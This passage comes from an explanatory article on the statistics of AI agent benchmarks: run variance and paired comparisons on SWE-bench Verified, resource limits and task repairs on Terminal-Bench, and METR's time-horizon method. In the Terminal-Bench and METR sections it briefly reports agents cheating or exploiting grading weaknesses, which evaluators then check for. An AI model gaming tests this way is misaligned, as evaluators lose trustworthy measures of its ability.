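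Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's hardly changed (63.5% and 63.8%). An evaluator who chose zero to get more consistent results would not have gotten them, and would have underrated DeepSWE-preview by 11 points.

### How many runs a 2-point gap needs

If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs per agent for 80% power at the 5% level is

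runs = 2 × (2.80 × σ / gap)²

The leading 2 is there because both agents' scores vary. With σ at 1.5 points and a gap of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 36 runs per agent. That number would fall to eight with the σ of the steadiest configuration in the study (0.7 points) and rise to 51 with that of the least steady (1.8 points).

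Nine runs require 4,500 attempts per agent. At the costs Vals AI lists, that comes to about $5,800 for Claude Opus 5 and $450 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores almost as high.

The calculation covers only these 500 tasks. Generalizing to software repair as a whole adds item-sampling variance, the random error that comes from which tasks were sampled. Comparing agents task by task reduces this variance.

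### Paired comparison

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract their results on each task and average the differences. The gap is the same as before, but its error is smaller. If A and B are the two agents' results on a task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. With pass/fail results, it equals the share of tasks that both solve minus the product of their pass rates. If one agent's success on a task were unrelated to the other's, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the random error. In practice, some tasks are easy for almost every agent and others are hard, so the covariance is positive.

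Suppose the systems from the earlier example, at 70% and 73%, attempt the same 500 tasks. Both solve 305 tasks, the weaker alone solves 45, the stronger alone solves 60, and neither solves 90. The covariance is 0.61 − 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.099, and the variance of the difference is 0.210 + 0.197 − 0.198 = 0.209, compared with 0.407 without pairing. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.9 points to 2.0, and the number of tasks needed for 80% power from about 3,550 to about 1,820.

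A quicker calculation uses only the 105 tasks on which the agents get different results, because the other 395 add nothing to the gap. The standard error is close to √105 / 500, which is again 2.0 points.

Counting disagreements also shows how large a lead must be to be statistically significant. If two agents are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. A lead of three tasks is most convincing when the agents disagree on only those three, but even then one agent or the other would win all three by chance one time in four. To reach the 5% level, the lead must be at least six tasks. On Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by three tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by four. All the scores there are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests one run per agent. If so, no analysis of these runs could tell the top three apart at that level.

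Pairing cancels only the difficulty that the agents share. The chance events within one agent's run have no connection with those in the other's, so both run variances remain in full:

variance of the gap = (item-sampling variance of the difference + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / runs) / items

Pairing shrinks the first term inside the brackets, and repeated runs shrink the second.

### A rule of thumb from 100,000 pairs

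The benefit of pairing depends on how alike two systems are. Wang measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests, excluding pairs whose scores clearly differed. On most tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate of one of the systems. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then about the same as that of a single score, whereas the unpaired formula makes it 1.4 times as large.

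Readers can judge published scores without the task-by-task results. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the gap between two agents' scores is about 2.0 points when both are near 70% and about 1.0 point when both are near 95%. With one run each, a lead must therefore exceed about 4 points at 70%, or about 2 points at 95%, to be statistically significant.

Wang derives the rule from a simple model of task difficulty. Both systems have the same chance u of solving a given task, and u varies across tasks according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so tasks cluster near certain failure and certain success. At a pass rate p of 50%, about a fifth of tasks have a chance of success below 10%, and another fifth have a chance above 90%.

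The variance of u in this distribution is p(1 − p)/2. The run variance on a task is u(1 − u). Its average over tasks is p(1 − p) minus the variance of u, so it is also p(1 − p)/2. Subtracting one system's result from the other's cancels the shared u but leaves both run variances, for a total of p(1 − p).

The model also predicts that run variance makes up half of the variance in one system's results. The median share, calculated from Bjarnason and colleagues' measurements of twelve configurations, is 51%. The shares range from 18% to 94%, partly because each configuration was run only ten times.

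Taken literally, the model is too strong, because it gives both systems the same chance on every task, so neither could be better at anything. Wang also found that the rule holds on the code-reasoning test CRUXEval at a low temperature, where item-sampling variance exceeds run variance and the derivation no longer applies. The measurements therefore support the rule better than the theory does. The rule fails for models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it fails for two entries from SWE-Fixer, which applied a fixed filter where other systems would draw a new answer.

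### Repeated runs after pairing

Once systems are paired, Wang found, run variance is usually larger than item-sampling variance at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from run variance. Repeated runs therefore help a paired comparison much more than they help a single score. Wang's figures for HumanEval, the test of 164 programming problems, show the combined effect for typical pairs of models near 50%:

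| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone removes about a third of the error, and the two together remove most of it. The last column includes no power requirement, and requiring 80% power would raise the 2 to 4 points to roughly 3 to 6.

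For SWE-bench Verified, Wang had only one answer per task from each agent on the public leaderboard. That is enough to measure the total error of a gap but not to split it. If the split resembles MATH500's, with the error from the choice of tasks at half the error from runs, the minimum detectable differences at 80% power for two agents near 70% are, in points:

| Runs per agent | Exactly these tasks | Tasks like these, paired | Tasks like these, unpaired |
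|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Without limit | 0 | 2.6 | 6.3 |

These figures imply that each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, close to the measured median of 1.5. In a paired comparison, most of the benefit of repeating runs comes from the first five. An unpaired comparison with nine runs per agent is less sensitive than a paired comparison with one run per agent.

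Systems with a common origin gain even more. Wang tracked the SWE-bench Verified scores of two models trained separately from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). A paired comparison with one answer per task gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7. Two equal models would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, which would happen by chance in about one in 2,000 comparisons.

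The increase is about what the formula predicts. Wang estimated that the error from the choice of tasks was one-sixth of the error from runs. At that ratio, five answers should multiply the z-score by 2.1, from 1.7 to 3.6. But the result applies only to these two trained models and does not show that one training method is better. Wang also compared models that differed only in the random seed of their training. On one test, they differed significantly more often than expected by chance, so confirming a method's advantage requires several training runs.

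### Limits of pairing and averaging

A paired standard error applies to two systems, so a leaderboard cannot list it beside a single entry. Two versions of one agent may fail on nearly the same tasks, which makes a small gap between them significant, while the same gap between one of them and an unrelated agent is not. Wang recommends that leaderboards calculate the error for every pair. This requires task-by-task results, not just a published average like Anthropic's 96.0%. The 88 entries on Vals AI's ranking form 3,828 pairs, and even if all the agents were equally good, about 190 pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level.

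Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule of thumb may not hold for essays or for scores from an LLM judge. Wang also did not correct for related items, even though the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. An agent that knows one project well may do better on all of that project's tasks.

Averaging also changes what a comparison measures. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true/false questions, one with a 60% chance of answering each one correctly and the other with 61%. Enough runs will show that the second is better. A user who gets one attempt at each question will hardly notice the difference, because the gap between two single runs has a standard error of 7 points. If users can ask many times and take the majority answer, both models score close to 100%.

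Retries can even reverse a ranking. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while a second always solves the same half and never solves the rest. The second averages 50% and the first 10%, but with enough attempts and a reliable way to check answers, the first solves every problem. For this reason, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing the average along with the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts and the share it solves every time. Devstral-2 on nano-agent averages 63.5%, and those two shares are 76.2% and 49.1% for five attempts.

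## Terminal-Bench: failures of the test machines and a short task list

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents use a computer's command line, where programmers type instructions as text. According to Epoch AI, each task consists of a written instruction, a container and a test script. The container is a sealed-off computing environment with its own files, programs and share of a machine's memory. The agent runs commands, installs software and edits files in the container until it finishes or runs out of time. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, says the script checks only the container's final state, so any route to that state counts.

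On Terminal-Bench the computer is part of the task, whereas on an exam such as AIME it only has to deliver the model's answer. An agent with the right plan still fails if the container runs out of memory halfway, and a slow server can use up time the agent needed.

The benchmark has had several versions since May 2025. Version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a ranking based on independent runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. First and third place are two tasks apart.

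### Six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) explains why the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because containers broke down, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The software that runs containers has two memory settings, an amount it guarantees and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use was enough to end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient service that let containers exceed their allocation for a while.

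To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same agent program on the same tasks under six settings. They ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended resources (1x) to no limit at all. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about +2 points |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

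Anthropic concludes that extra resources up to about 3x mostly prevent random crashes, which makes the test steadier without making it easier. Beyond 3x, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so prevented crashes would explain less than half of the rise even if every one had become a pass. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use methods that need a lot of memory.

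For example, in one task the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory, so the limit affects which model scores higher.

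The evidence for a turning point at 3x is weaker than for the overall effect. Anthropic gives a p-value of 0.40 for the rise from 1x to 3x, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large 40% of the time. For a rise of about 2 points, this implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −3 to +7. The true rise could be zero or as large as the 3.7-point drop in errors. With a similar standard error, the rise above 3x would not be significant on its own either.

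Anthropic advises other evaluators to set the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to prevent crashes but close enough that scores at the two ends are "within noise of each other". Running too few attempts increases the noise, so an evaluator can meet that condition even when the choice of limit affects scores. With a standard error of 2.4 points, an experiment would miss a real 3-point effect about three times in four.

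Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose with each increase and were 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. The effect was smaller than on Terminal-Bench, which makes sense because these tasks need fewer resources. If the pass rate was near 75% and run variance made up half of the total variance, as it typically does on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the rise is about 0.9 points, so the evidence is only moderate.

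### Random failures and fixed settings

Memory spikes and slow servers affect only some attempts. Repeated runs average out this variation unless they all share the same conditions. Anthropic's staff have seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers are busier at some hours, though they have not measured the effect. Five runs on one busy afternoon could all score lower for this reason, so Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several days.

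Averaging makes the score steadier but does not recover passes lost to crashes, because a crash can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. If crashes affect a random 5.8% of attempts, every system's long-run score and the gap between any two systems shrink by 5.8% of their original values.

A fixed setting has the same effect on every run, so it causes bias when evaluators choose different settings. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent OB-1 in first place. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, but the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, which lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks. The maintainers removed the score, as they explain in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). OB-1 later regained first place under the correct limits.

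Time limits and task repairs can affect a score more than the choice of model. Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview at 82% on version 2.0 with the standard time limits. With four hours per task and the repaired tasks of version 2.1, it scored 92.1%. Both conditions changed at once, so it is unclear from these scores how much each contributed. On the version 2.1 leaderboard published by Harbor, the platform that runs the benchmark, the top five entries are within 1.6 points of each other.

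### Repairs and new limits

The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine of the faults came from outside software that had changed since the tasks were written, according to the release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight more tasks had limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its test required the Spark dialect.

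In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents before and after these repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958. For 19 agents, that correlation still corresponds to a typical shift of about one and a half places, which is enough to change the leader.

Version 3.0 followed in July 2026 with 74 new and harder tasks, and version 4.0 recalibrated the tasks' limits a month later. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that left the scores unchanged. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Most remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its own output limit.

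These limits are more generous than Anthropic's advice implied, since Anthropic wanted a ceiling low enough to keep some pressure on resource use. In version 4.0, an agent that solves a task with resource-heavy tools gets the same credit as one that uses few resources, but small differences between test machines should matter less.

The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Models refused two of the eight, two had public solutions, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and current models always solved the other two. The agent's environment had changed, so every system had to run again. When only the test scripts change, as in version 4.1, which Snorkel AI announced in November 2026, the maintainers can regrade saved work rather than rerun the systems. Regrading also keeps random variation between runs out of the comparison between old and new scripts.

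### Tasks that every system solves

The maintainers remove a task as "saturated" when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. Such a task cannot help distinguish these models.

Suppose two agents pass 40 and 43 of 72 tasks and get different results on 15 of them. The lead is 4.2 points, with a standard error of √15 / 72, or 5.4 points. Adding two tasks that both agents always solve reduces the lead to 4.1 points and the standard error to 5.2, so the lead is still 0.77 standard errors. The longer test produces higher scores and narrower error bars but does not distinguish the agents any better.

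Strong systems had come to solve most of the tasks in version 2.0. In Terminal-Bench's results, GPT-5.5 solved 62 of the 89 tasks on all five attempts, 20 on some attempts and seven on none. A better system could improve on GPT-5.5 only on the 27 tasks it didn't solve every time. The other 62 may still show differences between weaker systems.

A short list of harder tasks can separate systems better than a longer list of easier ones. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that Anthropic's Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, with one run per system, the lead grew from 1.2 standard errors to 2.4. Version 2.1 would have needed about 380 tasks of the same kind, instead of 89, to match that. However, the maintainers picked a favorable pair. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 grew only from 4.3 points to 6.5.

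### What 66 tasks can distinguish

Cutting the list from 74 tasks to 66 would have increased the standard error by 6% (√(74 / 66) = 1.06) if the eight removed tasks had been as informative as the rest. The actual loss for comparing current models is smaller, because two of the tasks did not distinguish between them and the two with public solutions could have favored models that had seen the answers.

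The larger problem is that both task lists are short. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* shows margins of about 3 points around each score, but these reflect only run variance. Wang criticizes the benchmark's developers for leaving out item-sampling variance. Including it would widen the margin for Opus 5.5, which scored 64.8%, from ±3.1 points to about ±10.

A paired comparison reduces this error. Applying Wang's rule again, with five runs per system, gives these estimates in points for Opus 5.5's lead over three others:

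| Compared with | Lead | Standard error, exactly these tasks | Standard error, tasks like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Opus 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5.5 could be chance even on these 66 tasks. Opus 5.5 is clearly better than GPT-6 Astra on these tasks, but the result is not significant for similar tasks in general. Only its lead over Opus 5 is significant in both columns. For tasks like these, the minimum detectable difference at 80% power is about 11.4 points with 66 tasks, compared with 10.8 with 74.

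More runs would not reduce the standard error much. Even with unlimited runs, it would be about 3.5 points for tasks like these. The evaluation of Opus 5.5 already cost about $4,700.

### A few very hard tasks

Researchers who would distrust a multiple-choice test with 66 questions often accept an agent test with 66 tasks. Wang suggests this is because nobody can solve a very hard task by guessing. For example, a system that solved an important open problem would impress people even if that were the only task in the test.

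Wang replies that this works only while success is surprising. Suppose weak systems solve a certain task one time in 1,000 and strong systems one time in ten. A single success multiplies the odds that a system is strong by 100. But even a strong system fails nine times in ten, and each failure lowers the odds by only a tenth, so most attempts give almost no evidence of whether a system is strong.

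Chance affects results even when guessing is impossible. An agent cannot produce a working interpreter for MIPS programs by guessing, yet GPT-5.5 completed that task in only three of five attempts. Once several systems solve such tasks fairly often, a success is weak evidence of which system is better. If one system has a 30% chance of solving each task and another has a 40% chance, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 350 tasks per system in an unpaired comparison. The calculation would be the same for questions that can be guessed.

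A failure on a very hard task is also difficult to interpret, because the task may be broken. Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, checked whether the hardest ones in version 3.0 were solvable. Most were, but Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) reports that a few were not, even though they had passed every earlier check. Some had time limits too short for the work the reference solution required. One impossible task among 66 lowers every score by 1.5 points, but if it were the only task, every system would score zero regardless of ability.

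Wang adds that a pass/fail grade yields only one bit of information after hours of work, so smaller and harder tests would need to get more information from each task. Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced such a format in June. Each of its three "Challenges" is a single project that would take a team of experts months. The Challenges set no limit on time or resources, and most are scored on a scale rather than pass/fail. One project is to build software that draws 3D graphics according to the WebGL standard. The agent Devin, running Fable 5, passed 96.4% of the tests for WebGL 1.0 but 20.5% of those for version 2.0.

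Those percentages are more informative than a single failure, but they all describe one program from one attempt. An early design decision can affect hundreds of tests at once, so the test results are not independent. The maintainers present the Challenges as a complement to the longer task list, which covers a broader range of work.

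## METR's time-horizon tasks: lengthening a test whose items are costly

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, also tests agents on automatically graded computer tasks, but it reports a length of time instead of a pass rate. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes. The horizon doesn't measure the system's own working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

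Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's plot of horizons against release dates has become some of the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving. To keep extending the plot, METR needs ever longer tasks, which are expensive to make and to time.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

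The system then attempts every task six times, according to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the system exploited a weakness in the grading.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A stronger system has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if every fourfold increase in length divides the odds by three, a system with a one-hour horizon completes 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks.

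Finally, METR calculates an interval for the horizon by bootstrapping, which imitates drawing a new test by sampling at random from the old one. Each repetition samples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, so that some are picked several times and others not at all. A new curve is fitted to the sample to calculate its horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. Because the tasks are resampled, the interval accounts for uncertainty about performance on similar tasks, unlike Terminal-Bench's published margins.

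Narrowing the interval requires more tasks, because repeated runs on the same tasks help little. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chances of success on the mixed third are spread evenly between 0 and 1, differences between tasks account for nearly 80% of the variance, and six runs per task instead of one reduce the standard error by only about a tenth. Across 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, whereas a curve based on human time alone, with independent runs, would predict about 60%.

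### When a system outgrows the suite

The tasks also have to be the right length. The information a pass/fail result gives about the position of the curve is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the system's chance of passing. This product is 0.25 when the system passes half the time and 0.02 when it passes 98% of the time. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks under four minutes, and argues that these tasks add almost no information. If the slope of the curve is known, the 82 tasks together give about as much information about its position as six tasks that the system passes half the time.

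A simplified example shows what happens at the top of the range. Suppose a suite has 31 long tasks, each of which takes a person 16 hours, and the odds again fall by a factor of three with each fourfold increase in length. With one attempt per task, the expected results are:

| Time horizon | Chance on each task | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 25% | 7.8 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 15.5 |
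| 64 hours | 75% | 23.3 |
| 256 hours | 90% | 27.9 |
| 1,024 hours | 96% | 29.9 |

Raising the horizon from 4 hours to 16 adds almost eight expected passes, while raising it from 256 hours to 1,024 adds two. A system that passes 16 tasks is very unlikely to have a horizon of either 4 or 64 hours, because 16 is about three standard deviations from the number of passes expected at either horizon. A system that passes 28 could have a horizon of roughly 64 to 1,024 hours. The results rule out low horizons much better than high ones, so the interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

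In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The interval was wider above the estimate than below it. The upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, while the estimate was 2.6 times the lower end.

A few results on the longer tasks can also move the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum critique, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. METR still put its horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

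### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could cheat or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The added tasks came from HCAST, a collection METR had already drawn on for the first version. They had passed METR's quality checks since then.

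METR re-estimated 14 systems. These are some of the horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns divide the upper end of each interval by the lower end:

| System | Old suite | New suite | Ratio, old | Ratio, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
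| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The additional long tasks helped most where they were most needed, shrinking the interval for Opus 4.5 by 40% on a logarithmic scale. This is about what one would expect, since going from 14 to 31 independent tasks would shrink a standard error by a third. GPT-5's interval did not shrink, probably because its estimate rose by 55%, into a range where tasks are scarcer.

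The estimates rose for recent systems and fell by 35% and 57% for the two GPT-4 versions, so the doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the two suites agree, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and two-thirds of the new suite came from the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that new items are like the old ones, but the lengthened test measures something slightly different from the original.

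METR also changed the software that runs the tests, and checked the change by running five systems on the old tasks under both programs. Every horizon under the new program lay well inside the interval from the old one. For example, o3's horizon went from 94 minutes, with an interval of 49 to 171, to 78 minutes. But a paired comparison, task by task, showed that o3 and GPT-4o had scored significantly higher with the old program.

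Pairing matters just as much when comparing systems. If two systems have intervals as wide as GPT-5's, an unpaired comparison reaches 80% power only when one horizon is about four times the other. Readers who compare two published intervals by eye are making this weaker, unpaired comparison.

### What a long task costs

*You're gonna need a bigger boat* says the problem is easy to fix and that METR, which has the money, should add tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. METR's announcement gives no price for a task, but its method sets a minimum for the human work needed to time one. Four successful attempts at an eight-hour task take 32 hours of skilled work. To halve the interval for a system at this level, METR would need about four times as many long tasks, or 93 more, and timing them would take at least 3,000 hours. Timing a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours. Failed attempts,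 task design and quality checks would add to these hours.

People completed only five of the 31 long tasks in METR's new suite under timed conditions, one fewer than in the old suite. The other 26 have estimated times. The added tasks reduced item-sampling variance, but their lengths are less certain.

METR also cannot build a long task by stringing short ones together. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A long task would be something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The task must also be self-contained and gradable by a program.

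### Tasks from the same family

Lengthening a suite with variants of an existing task takes less work than writing new tasks, because the variants can reuse many of the original's files and test scripts. But each variant adds less information than an unrelated task would, as with the altered AIME problems.

Miller's clustered standard error, which gave the threefold correction on the reading test DROP, accounts for this. The calculation subtracts the overall average from each task's score, adds up these deviations within each family, squares the family totals and sums the squares. Dividing that sum by the square of the number of tasks gives the variance of the average. If the tasks in a family are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the result is about the same as the simple formula gives. If all ten tasks in a family score 0.4 above the average, the family total is 4 and its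 square is 16, whereas the squares of the ten separate deviations add up to only 1.6.

With families of equal size m and a correlation of ρ between the scores of any two tasks in a family, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The effective number of items, meaning the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision, is therefore

effective number = number of tasks / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

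For 200 tasks in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the suite is as informative as about 54 independent tasks. The correct standard error is 1.9 times the one calculated by treating all 200 tasks as independent.

By the same formula, new tasks raise the effective number more when they come from new families. Doubling this suite by adding ten tasks to each of the 20 families raises the effective number only from 54 to 60, and adding still more tasks to those families can never raise it above 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Adding the same 200 tasks as 20 new families of ten would raise it to 108.

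METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about three per family. If the correlation within families were 0.3, the tasks would be equivalent to at most about 146 independent ones, and fewer if some families are much larger than others. To allow for this, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size when it fits the curve. A family of ten therefore counts as 3.2 tasks, close to the 2.7 independent tasks it would be equivalent to at a correlation of 0.3. The bootstrap also draws whole families, so the interval reflects the small number of families.

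### Longer tasks since January 2026

The gain in precision did not hold for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added three weeks after releasing the new suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally and attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower end, a slightly larger ratio than for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. At a doubling time of 131 days, the interval spans about 16 months of progress.

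METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the suite was nearly saturated and that measuring stronger systems would require even longer tasks. In April, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of coding tasks that take people weeks. Agents completed some of them, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

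Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger revision on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revised suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

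The update also covers work that calls for judgment. In one task, systems design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Tasks like this need expert time for every answer, so they are costly to grade as well as to create.

### Errors in the human times

Adding tasks reduces the random error in a time horizon, but the horizon also depends on estimates of how long each task takes humans, which METR's bootstrap treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data without that assumption and found that the intervals widen by 14%. The effect is modest because independent errors average out across tasks. If people differ by a factor of 2.3 in how long they take, the mean of four times is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but it is too long for some tasks and too short for others.

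Adding tasks does not average out errors that all go in the same direction. If every human time is too low by some factor, every horizon is too low by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. There is evidence of errors in both directions. METR uses only successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer, and accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. But METR believes its times are probably too long for experts, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone doing equivalent work in their job.

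The doubling time is much more reliable, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect it. If METR's harder tasks went to more capable people, the times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent systems would be too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

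The shape of the curve is another source of bias. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is roughly true overall, but that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Using a curve that allows for this flat stretch moves the estimates for some systems in that range outside METR's 95% intervals, but barely changes the estimates for the strongest systems. The curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, for tasks that take several days, but we can't tell which from the existing tasks.

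Faulty tasks matter more as the required success rate rises. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A system that passed all 300 would have a true failure rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could pass more than 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every system.

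## GPQA Diamond and MMLU: statistical models and choice of items in place of more items

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to marketing. Evaluators grade both with an answer key, so there is almost no grading error. GPQA Diamond is short, and only specialists can write more questions for it. Running all of MMLU is expensive for developers who test a system hundreds of times during training. Evaluators can improve precision on both benchmarks without writing new questions, by fitting a statistical model to the results or by choosing the most informative questions.

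### A statistical model of the results

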